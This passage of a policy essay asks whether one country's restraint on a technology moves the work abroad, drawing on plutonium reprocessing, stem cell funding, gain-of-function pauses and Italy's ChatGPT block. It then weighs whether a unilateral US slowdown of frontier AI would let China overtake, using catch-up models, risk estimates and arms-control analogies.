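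Carter's deferral of commercial reprocessing in the United States probably caused little of the reprocessing done abroad. Japan had started building the Tokai plant in 1971, and Britain and France were already offering reprocessing to foreign customers before Carter took office. American power companies stored their used fuel instead of sending it to La Hague. An American plant might have won some of the Japanese contracts, so the deferral may have displaced some work, but nobody can know how much.

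The domestic cutback was also smaller than it looked. According to an account published by PBS, the owners of one American plant had given up when regulators demanded earthquake protection, and another plant never operated. That left Barnwell, a full-sized plant under construction in South Carolina. Carter denied it federal encouragement and funding in his statement, a copy of which is kept by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

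Clements (2024), a campaigner against reprocessing, notes that President Reagan reversed the policy in 1981. But no company finished the Barnwell plant or built another, because fresh uranium was cheap and reprocessing was expensive. The United States would therefore probably have done little commercial reprocessing even without Carter's decision.

Keeny argues in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that events "dramatically demonstrated the wisdom" of deferring reprocessing. He had led a study that recommended the deferral, so he was defending his own advice. He was right that the United States lost little by waiting, but that doesn't show that other countries followed its example. By 1993 President Clinton had accepted that Western Europe and Japan would go on reprocessing.

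### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually destroy an embryo to start a new line of them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money, but they needed separate laboratories and equipment. The limit lasted until March 2009.

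Early results suggested that the United States was falling behind in human embryonic stem cell research. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found 132 papers that used or derived these cells between 1998 and 2004, and a gap between American and foreign publication rates that opened after 2002. The gap alone doesn't establish its cause, since many sciences were spreading to more countries at the time.

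In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) therefore compared papers that built on the main stem cell discoveries with papers that built on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes discovered at about the same time. Bush's policy did not cover RNA interference, so that field gave an idea of how American stem cell research would have developed without the limit. They found that American stem cell output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, thanks to elite universities and scientists with foreign partners.

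Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American research. Americans contributed to 34 percent of 1,847 embryonic stem cell papers from 1999 to 2010, the same as their share of RNA interference papers and higher than their 29 percent share of other stem cell papers. The American share could still have fallen temporarily, because the field produced few papers in its first years and the figure for the whole period mostly reflects later ones.

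Whether studies find a decline in the American contribution also depends on which papers they count. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, found none. By their account, studies find a decline if they count papers citing the 1998 breakthrough, but not if they count only papers that derived or used the cells.

The limit did the most damage to the work it targeted, the derivation of new cell lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that the American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 13.89 percent in 2002–2005. China and Britain each gained 16.67 percentage points, and South Korea gained 8.33. Meanwhile, the American share of all embryonic stem cell papers rose from about 22 to 30 percent.

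These derivation figures come from only 94 papers over eleven years. The percentages are consistent with as few as two American contributions out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second, so the number of American contributions may have grown while the American share fell. Shares are also a poor measure of displacement because if one country's research disappears without moving abroad, every other country's share still rises.

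Some of the foreign growth in stem cell research was probably a response to Bush's policy. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews with people in China, India and Brazil who described American reluctance as a chance to get ahead. But the American share of papers on RNA interference, a field with no such limit, also fell, from 47 to 34 percent. Much of the foreign growth in stem cell research would therefore have happened anyway.

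Fewer scientists left than the warnings of a brain drain suggested. A survey by Aaron Levine found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other biomedical scientists to have received a job offer from abroad, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes that there were too few foreign offers for firm conclusions, and that scientists who received offers did not necessarily move. Records of where scientists published show a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003, too small to be statistically significant.

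Other scientists stayed but cut back their research. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego told The Scientist that he was "limiting my effort in this field" (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*). Cutbacks like this lower the displacement rate, because the dropped work does not necessarily resume elsewhere.

The clearest movement was within the United States. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, and American states together provided $250 million in 2007. Publications grew quickly in states that funded the research early and declined in those that never did. Almost 30 percent of American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. State money and foreign partners replaced much of what the federal government withheld, so scientists had less reason to emigrate.

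### The pause on virus experiments

In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a virus new abilities. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the pause covered work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. It applied to every federal agency, but an agency's head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

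The pause first halted 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health, which later let ten resume. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

There is no good evidence that the halted projects moved abroad, but a field this small is almost impossible to study statistically. Foreign work from these years is not enough to show displacement. Chinese scientists in Harbin published experiments on hybrid bird flu viruses in 2013, before the pause. An American grant that began in May 2014, also before the pause, supported coronavirus research in Wuhan. Officials decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover that research, a decision critics still dispute. The decision may show that the rule was too narrow or that officials applied it badly,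 but the pause did not cause the work to move to China.

The pause also reached at least one foreign laboratory. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam, one of the two that had made bird flu spread between mammals, depended partly on American funding and had to wait for American approval too. A funder can limit displacement this way as long as foreign scientists have no other source of money.

American policy has since become stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready, and to end funding for such research in China, in other countries of concern, and wherever oversight was inadequate. He also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

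### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy restricted the use of a technology rather than research on it. On 1 April 2023 its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian users' output, measured by software releases, fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered. But only about one user in forty published a release on a given day, and other measures of activity showed no significant change.

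Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result a year later in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days from 27 March and the four from 3 April. If Italians had changed in the same way as the others between the two periods, the block would have had no measurable effect.

Overall output did not change significantly. On an average day about 23 percent of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the block raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5, so an average fall of more than about 4 percent is unlikely. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two days, perhaps because they spent less time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported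 problems.

*Beyond Code* (2025) finds instead that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block. It also warns that circumvention makes the measured effect too small. If a share *s* of users get around a block and lose nothing, then

measured effect = (1 − *s*) × true effect

With half of users getting around the block, a measured fall of 8.7 percent would mean a fall of 17.4 percent for the rest. The two studies still differ on whether average output fell, so the economic cost of the block is unclear.

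There is better evidence that many Italians looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day, Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher in Italy than it would otherwise have been. Over that week it was 21 points higher on average. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. These figures don't measure how many people regained access, because people who search for a VPN may not use one, and many employers forbid VPNs.

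People who evaded Italy's block kept using the same American service and changed only their apparent location. The block is therefore good evidence of how easily people can evade a limit on an online service, but poor evidence of whether a limit on developing AI would send laboratories abroad.

### What raises and lowers displacement

Displacement is higher when people and money can move easily. Stem cell scientists needed little more than a laboratory and a willing funder, and several governments offered both. But moving also depends on personal ties. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive rules helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China's appeal to Americans was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora. Facilities are harder to move than scientists. The half-built plant at Barnwell, for example, could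 not be moved to France.

When a foreign market is open, customers can buy there what their own country restricts, so they don't need to move. Italians did something similar when they used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Narrow rules are also easier to get around. Bush restricted only federal money for embryonic stem cell research, so most of the replacement funding came from within the United States. A ban on the research itself would have blocked that funding too and given scientists a stronger reason to emigrate. It might also have reduced research more overall. Countries with restrictive stem cell laws, including Germany and Japan, produced 11 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 28 percent of other stem cell papers.

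A large home market reduces displacement if the rule covers everything sold there, because a company that moves abroad must still comply or lose its customers at home. Italy is only a medium-sized market, but its regulator was enforcing a European Union law. OpenAI could not escape that law by serving Europeans from another member state, and it made changes to get ChatGPT back into Italy.

A government that controls a scarce input can also help limit displacement abroad, if it is prepared to withhold that input. Other countries needed American permission to reprocess fuel that came from the United States, so Carter could have obstructed Japan's plans, but he let the Tokai plant open after months of negotiation. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy* (1977) describes a petition by environmental groups objecting that an American agency had too easily approved shipments of fuel for reprocessing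 abroad. Refusing an ally strains relations, and it encourages other countries to find a new supplier, as Western Europe did by building its own uranium enrichment plants.

Displacement falls furthest when foreign regulators copy the rule, because the restricted activity then has fewer places to move. In 2012, flu researchers from several countries achieved something similar without governments by agreeing to stop the most controversial bird flu experiments for 60 days. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* reports that the pause lasted more than eight months. Since the leading groups all took part, none of them could use the pause to get ahead of the others.

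Governments tend to copy the parts of a rule that suit them. France announced in December 1976 that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977, but both continued to reprocess fuel. Carter's decision to defer commercial reprocessing was especially hard for France and Japan to copy because they had little coal or oil and saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imported fuel. The United States had plenty of coal and uranium and could easily wait to use plutonium. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Spain opened its own investigation and European data protection authorities set up a joint task force, but no other EU country blocked the service.

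## What a rival would gain if one country slowed AI

With frontier AI, displacement is a smaller worry than competition from a rival that already has capable companies. If the United States slowed alone, Chinese companies could keep working and perhaps overtake American ones. How likely this is depends on the size of the American lead, how much China learns from American work and how long the slowdown lasts.

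### Ways to slow down

A government could cap the size of training runs, make companies wait for a licence before they go further, or halt frontier development completely.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes in detail a cap that would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, meaning the work done by AI chips, and would gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Companies could still run their existing models. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, but he argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

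A fixed cap on training compute would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years at those rates, a company training at the cap could get results that would have taken 9 to 3,600 times as much compute when the cap was set. To stop progress, the government would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research.

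A licensing delay would set the leader back less than a halt, which could give a rival much longer to catch up. Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks it reasonable to make dangerous development illegal until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. If certification took three months and the company did other research in the meantime, a rival would gain less than three months on each model.

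### The American lead and the two governments' positions

Estimates of how far China trails the United States are rough. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, so it is old for this field, and a gap in test scores can't be converted directly into months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a lead of four to eight months for a scenario with one leading country and one follower, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement of China.

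Control of advanced chips is a clearer American advantage, though the United States shares it with its partners. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines they need. Many of the chips come from Taiwan. Washington can use export controls to limit what China buys, but it has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Smuggling weakens the controls further. If the United States slowed its own companies while letting China buy more chips, it would lose its lead faster.

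President Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI development. In September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay there, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Later that month he hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

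The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The main difference is that the Americans write "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese write "AI". Neither quoted passage contains a promise to slow down.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would keep competing but expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that at the September meeting Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An American slowdown would therefore require a change of policy in Washington, and neither statement shows how Beijing would respond to a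 slowdown.

### How a follower catches a halted leader

The economist Li Gan has modelled what happens when the leading country stops and the follower does not. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In the simplest version,

follower's progress each month = *a* + *δG*

where *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan sets *δ* at 0.106.

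If the follower did no research of its own, the gap after *t* months would be

*G* = *G*₀e^(−0.106*t*)

where *G*₀ is the gap when the leader stops. The gap would halve in about 6.5 months. After a year 28 percent of it would remain, and after two years 8 percent, but it would never close. A follower can copy only what the leader has already done, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer.

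With some research of its own, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*) / *δ*

months. In Gan's main example diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, so *δG*₀/*a* is about 4.4 and *T* is about 16 months. The full model gives 12 months, because the follower's compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up its research. A leader that is six months ahead could therefore stop for up to 12 months before losing its lead.

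However, Gan did not discover the 12 months. He took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and chose the other numbers to fit them. The model's contribution is to show what would have to be true for both figures to hold, namely that the follower relies heavily on the leader. Its own research would have to be as weak as if it had only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That seems too low for China, whose companies already train competitive models. With a stronger follower, the leader has less time:

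| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 |

All five followers start six months behind the leader. The last one can repeat the leader's past six months of work in 4.4 months because it has more chips than the leader had at the time.

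A leader that slows down can stay ahead as long as its research advances at least as fast as the follower's own. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on making AI more capable. Against the weak follower of the main example, it could cut that share to about 0.9 percent and still stay ahead. At 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But a leader that is only just ahead has almost no time to react if something goes wrong.

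In this model, the follower improves its position relative to the leader, but it doesn't reach any level of capability sooner than it would have if the leader had carried on. If it depends on diffusion, it reaches each level later, because the leader has produced less for it to copy. The follower isn't exploiting the pause in the strict sense, since it works at full speed either way. Gan's follower cannot change its effort in response to the pause, whereas in reality China might spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead, or less if it felt less threatened.

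### Why slowing at home can raise the risk worldwide

Gan also estimates the chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI, in either country. He assumes that the leader's AI alone would create a 75 percent chance if developed at full speed, again using a figure from the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The results depend heavily on whether the follower's AI stops being dangerous once the first country reaches the model's most advanced level, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger could end then, perhaps because the leader intervenes, or continue until the follower reaches that level too.

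| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute used for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute used for customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
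| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research only with models that are some months old | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global risk from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent respectively in the middle column. Both slow the leader most towards the end, when AI is most capable and dangerous. This gives the follower time to draw close with an equally powerful but less safe system. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period avoids much of this.

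But the right-hand column is evidence against treating this as a general objection to domestic rules. If the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes, the ceiling has no visible effect, the limit on research models helps slightly, and the pause achieves much less. The best argument for a pause and the best argument against a risk ceiling therefore both depend on the leader being able to end the danger from its rival's AI. Gan assumes this ability but doesn't explain how the leader would get it.

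Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and these percentages are not forecasts. When he doubles the length of the dangerous period from 18 to 36 months, the risk with even the best-timed pause rises from 29 to 49 percent. A more robust conclusion is that a pause helps mainly if the leader uses it to make AI safer. This follows from how the model treats safety research, but it would also hold in most reasonable models.

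### Is slowing alone surrender?

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win the AI race. In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race without it, according to Abiri. Congress did not pass the ban. The same argument against a slowdown holds only if China did not slow down too, if it would overtake the United States before the slowdown ended, and if the leading country could then dominate the other.

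Whether China would take the lead depends on the kind of slowdown. A licensing delay of a few months is shorter than almost every catch-up time in Gan's table, though repeated delays could add up. An indefinite halt would eventually let any follower that does its own research overtake the leader. The charge of surrender is therefore much fairer against an indefinite halt than against a licensing requirement.

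The assumption about dominance is less certain. Some writers expect that the first country with very powerful AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this is possible, because the leading country would have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation, which requires several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. If they are right, a few months in second place would be only a setback, though possibly a serious one if the leader used its AI for cyberattacks.

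If such an advantage is possible, racing for it is also risky. Patell and Guest point out that China might attack the United States to stop it from gaining the advantage first, even if China is wrong about what AI can do. The belief that AI could give one country this advantage makes slowing look like surrender, but it would also give a rival a reason to stop the United States from winning.

### Spending part of a lead on safety

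A leading country could stay in the race and slow down only at the most dangerous moment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then give up part of it to get safety right. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even if others will pull ahead.

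Gan's results support the basic idea, since a leader that pauses for safety research lowers the risk and keeps its place. But the leader has to know how large its lead is. If American officials planned a 10-month pause because they assumed they had a 12-month lead, but China had as much compute as they did, China would pass them in the fifth month. They might not notice, because AI is much harder to count than missiles and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government could guard against this by pausing for less time than it thinks it has and repeatedly checking the follower's progress.

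The leader can also delay the follower's catch-up. In Gan's model, halving diffusion from leader to follower adds almost three months to the catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half months. Better security at AI companies could reduce diffusion, and tighter chip export controls could slow the follower's research, but Gan doesn't consider what these measures would cost or whether they would work.

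Rendall and colleagues raise two other objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. He assumes that China would not go to war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also assumes that the American government would give up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. The second objection is more immediate. A government that has justified every decision by the need to stay ahead will find it hard to give up part of its lead just when AI becomes most valuable. Carlsmith adds that if every country races to build a lead it can later use for safety, none may end up with much of one.

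Some safety work doesn't require a lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States do safety research on its own and share the results, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Gan's model, if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes, a pause leaves a 94 percent risk. The risk falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A real government would have to make sure the research it shared did not also make its rival's AI more capable.

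### Whether racing is the greater danger

Rendall and colleagues think a race would be worse than the risk of falling behind. The United States might lose the race anyway. Fear of a sudden shift in power could also lead to war, particularly over Taiwan and its chip factories, and hurried developers might lose control of superintelligence. A race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together.

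They recommend safety research and cooperation, but they don't conclude that the United States should halt alone. They doubt that restrictions on AI capabilities could last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware. They argue mainly against provoking a race that they think China has not yet joined.

It is difficult to check whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. They also cite a 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The United States has less to fear from slowing down if China isn't racing, but if China is racing in secret, an American slowdown would remove only the danger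 from American AI development.

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show why a rival's plans matter so much. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Suppose also that extinction is worth 0 to you, a surviving world led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth *r*, and a shared one is worth halfway between 1 and *r*.

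| Your country's choice | If the rival rushes | If the rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rush and arrive first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go slowly | 0.4*r* | 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2 |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, as long as you prefer your own leadership to the rival's. If the rival goes slowly, you do better by going slowly whenever *r* is more than about 0.11, so only a government that considers a world led by its rival almost as bad as extinction would rush regardless. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in a Prisoners' Dilemma, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, so a visible slowdown could help if it changed what the rival expected.

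The probabilities are invented, and Carlsmith recognises that a government may not believe in the danger at all. Such a government would rush whatever others did, much as Evangelista thought the United States preferred to stay armed in the 1950s. Slowing down alone is therefore a reasonable gamble only if the rival shares the fear of losing control. A country that started with a short delay would lose less if it had misjudged its rival.

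### Whether rules cost the lead

Abiri argues that safety rules are compatible with leadership in AI. He says a lead in AI disappears within months, so a country gains little by giving up safety for speed, and that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also thinks deregulation makes a country less safe, for instance by making it easier for others to get help with biological weapons.

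His point about short leads is persuasive against abolishing rules to gain a few months. It is less reassuring for a country that wants to stop, because a small lead also leaves little time before the rival catches up. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which required companies to make cleaner products. Companies could respond by inventing better ones. A duty to test and report on AI models may work similarly, but a ban on training larger models would not, because it forbids the improvement itself.

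The European Union has nevertheless eased its own rules. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and many of these duties were to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in effect from 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because technical standards were late and partly to reduce the burden on business. The same law also added new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate images.

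The postponed duties mostly concern how companies use AI, not how fast they develop frontier models, and Europe was not leading the field when it delayed them. The case therefore can't show whether such rules would have made a leading country fall behind. Still, the delay shows that a government may postpone fairly modest rules before finding out what they would cost, which makes it harder to believe that one would maintain a much more expensive halt while a rival continued.

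## How AI differs from the weapons that states gave up

Critics of arms control for AI often object that AI differs too much from nuclear or biological weapons for the earlier cases to be much of a guide. Many of the differences they point to make it harder for a country to slow down alone. But the danger of losing control of AI, which most weapons don't pose, may give a country a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

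| Claimed difference | Closest historical case | Does it make slowing alone harder? |
|---|---|---|
| AI has great economic and military value | Plutonium reprocessing | Yes, especially for a broad halt |
| AI is still improving quickly | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes |
| Private firms develop AI | Stem cell research | Politically, but not legally |
| Outsiders can't easily see what a rival trains | Soviet biological weapons | Yes |
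| Computing power keeps growing during a halt | Soviet test preparations before September 1961 | Mainly when the halt ends |
| Rivals can copy or steal models | Soviet spying on the atomic bomb | Only for existing models |
| The first to arrive may gain a decisive advantage | American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Yes, if leaders believe it |
| Not everyone has seen the danger | Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Yes |

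### Value and the pace of progress

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to electricity and think a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little value, which matches the record of unilateral cuts. Chemical weapons are one exception. Most states do without them, even though the mere threat of gas is useful because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks (CNAS, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, 2022). But these states hold back partly because they fear retaliation in kind, which is not a reason to give up a weapon unilaterally.

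Plutonium reprocessing is the closest case to AI, because it had both commercial and military uses when Carter deferred it. But uranium was cheap, so the United States lost little by waiting, and a country that stopped developing AI could lose much more. A government could limit that loss by stopping companies from training stronger models while still letting them sell the ones they have. It would then give up only what the next generation adds. That could still be a lot, so the earlier cases are a better guide to a short halt in training stronger models than to a general retreat from AI.

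AI is also improving quickly, whereas states have often given up weapons whose development had levelled off. The nearest exception is the test halt of 1958, which began while designers still had warheads to develop and lasted less than three years. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating (cited in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). This is a problem for treaties but an argument for unilateral steps, which a government can take in weeks.

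A more serious problem is that rules for a changing technology go out of date. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres and still technically comply. Lamberth and Scharre reply that armies may find it easier to give up weapons they don't yet rely on. For example, states banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons on the seabed in advance. But those bans were narrow, and many countries joined them. A country slowing AI alone would have to keep revising its rules, and would probably find restraint harder the longer it waited to start.

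### Private developers

Kissinger and Allison also observed that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading the development of AI and may give too little weight to national interests. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the American armed forces rely far more on civilian innovation now than they did in the Cold War. He also thinks AI experts are closer to commercial interests than were the nuclear scientists who once advised governments.

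The stem cell case shows that a government can restrain the wrong part of an industry. Bush limited only federal funding for the research, and other funders replaced much of it. Frontier AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a government that wanted to restrain them would have to regulate them directly.

A government can unilaterally halt AI models even when a private company owns them. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it said that the weakness officials were worried about could already be reproduced in rival systems. Private ownership does mean that companies will lobby against a halt and customers will complain.

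### What outsiders can see and steal

Nuclear weapons have physical properties that inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 missile treaty, according to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining whether an AI model is dangerous. A state could also change its software after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build another missile.

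The closest case to AI is the Soviet biological programme, which stayed hidden in supposedly civilian factories. The best way to deal with similar concealment in AI is to monitor the chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Baker which argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they prepared the methods early and concentrated on hardware. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

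A country can begin a halt alone without inspections, but it needs to know how fast its rival is catching up. Being deceived could harm it more than Soviet cheating on germ weapons harmed the United States after 1969, because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. A country that had stopped developing AI might have no such substitute, so it would need good intelligence about its rival's chips and data centres before it stopped.

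Theft is a related problem. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord argues from this case that even with the Manhattan Project's level of security, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

A trained model is also easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Someone who steals a design still has to make plutonium or enriched uranium, while running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Lamberth and Scharre note that Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum, and that open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

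However, a leader that stops training new systems gives its rival less to copy, which in Gan's model slows the rival down. The ease of copying matters more for systems that already exist. When the American army destroyed its anthrax, there was less anthrax in the world, but deleting an AI system that others have copied would achieve very little, so restraint has to start before companies train the dangerous system.

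### Computing power that grows during a halt

If a government stops large training runs but chips and methods keep improving, the first run after the halt could be a big jump. Suppose the performance of chips doubles every *h* months and the computation needed for a given result halves every *s* months. After a halt of *t* months, a training run using the same number of chips for the same time would be more effective by a factor of

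2^(*t*/*h* + *t*/*s*)

Lamberth and Scharre give a doubling time of 30 months for hardware and report that the computation needed for one image recognition task halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At those rates, the jump would be about 3.3-fold after a one-year halt and 11-fold after a two-year halt. It would be larger if companies also bought more chips during the halt. The figures are old, and progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to frontier models, so these estimates only illustrate how the jump grows with the length of the halt.

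Something similar happened in 1961, when the Soviet Union ended the halt in nuclear testing with a rapid series of tests it had prepared during the halt.

The jump after a halt would bring several stages of progress at once, leaving less time to notice problems between them, though it wouldn't take AI beyond where it would have been without the halt. A government would therefore have to plan the end of a halt as carefully as the beginning. It could reduce the danger by limiting purchases of new chips, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

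### The possibility of a decisive lead

Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The first country to have it might be able to disarm a nuclear rival. None of the weapons in the earlier cases offered a comparable advantage when states gave them up.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. The United States considered giving it up. Its Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have put an international body in control of the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The United States then kept its bombs, so this precedent suggests that a country with such a lead will offer at most to share control.

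But the monopoly didn't let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, and a lead in AI might not either. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Other writers they cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Nobody can settle this in advance, and restraint depends on what leaders believe. A government that expected the next model to decide the contest would be very unlikely to stop alone.

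### A danger that not everyone has seen

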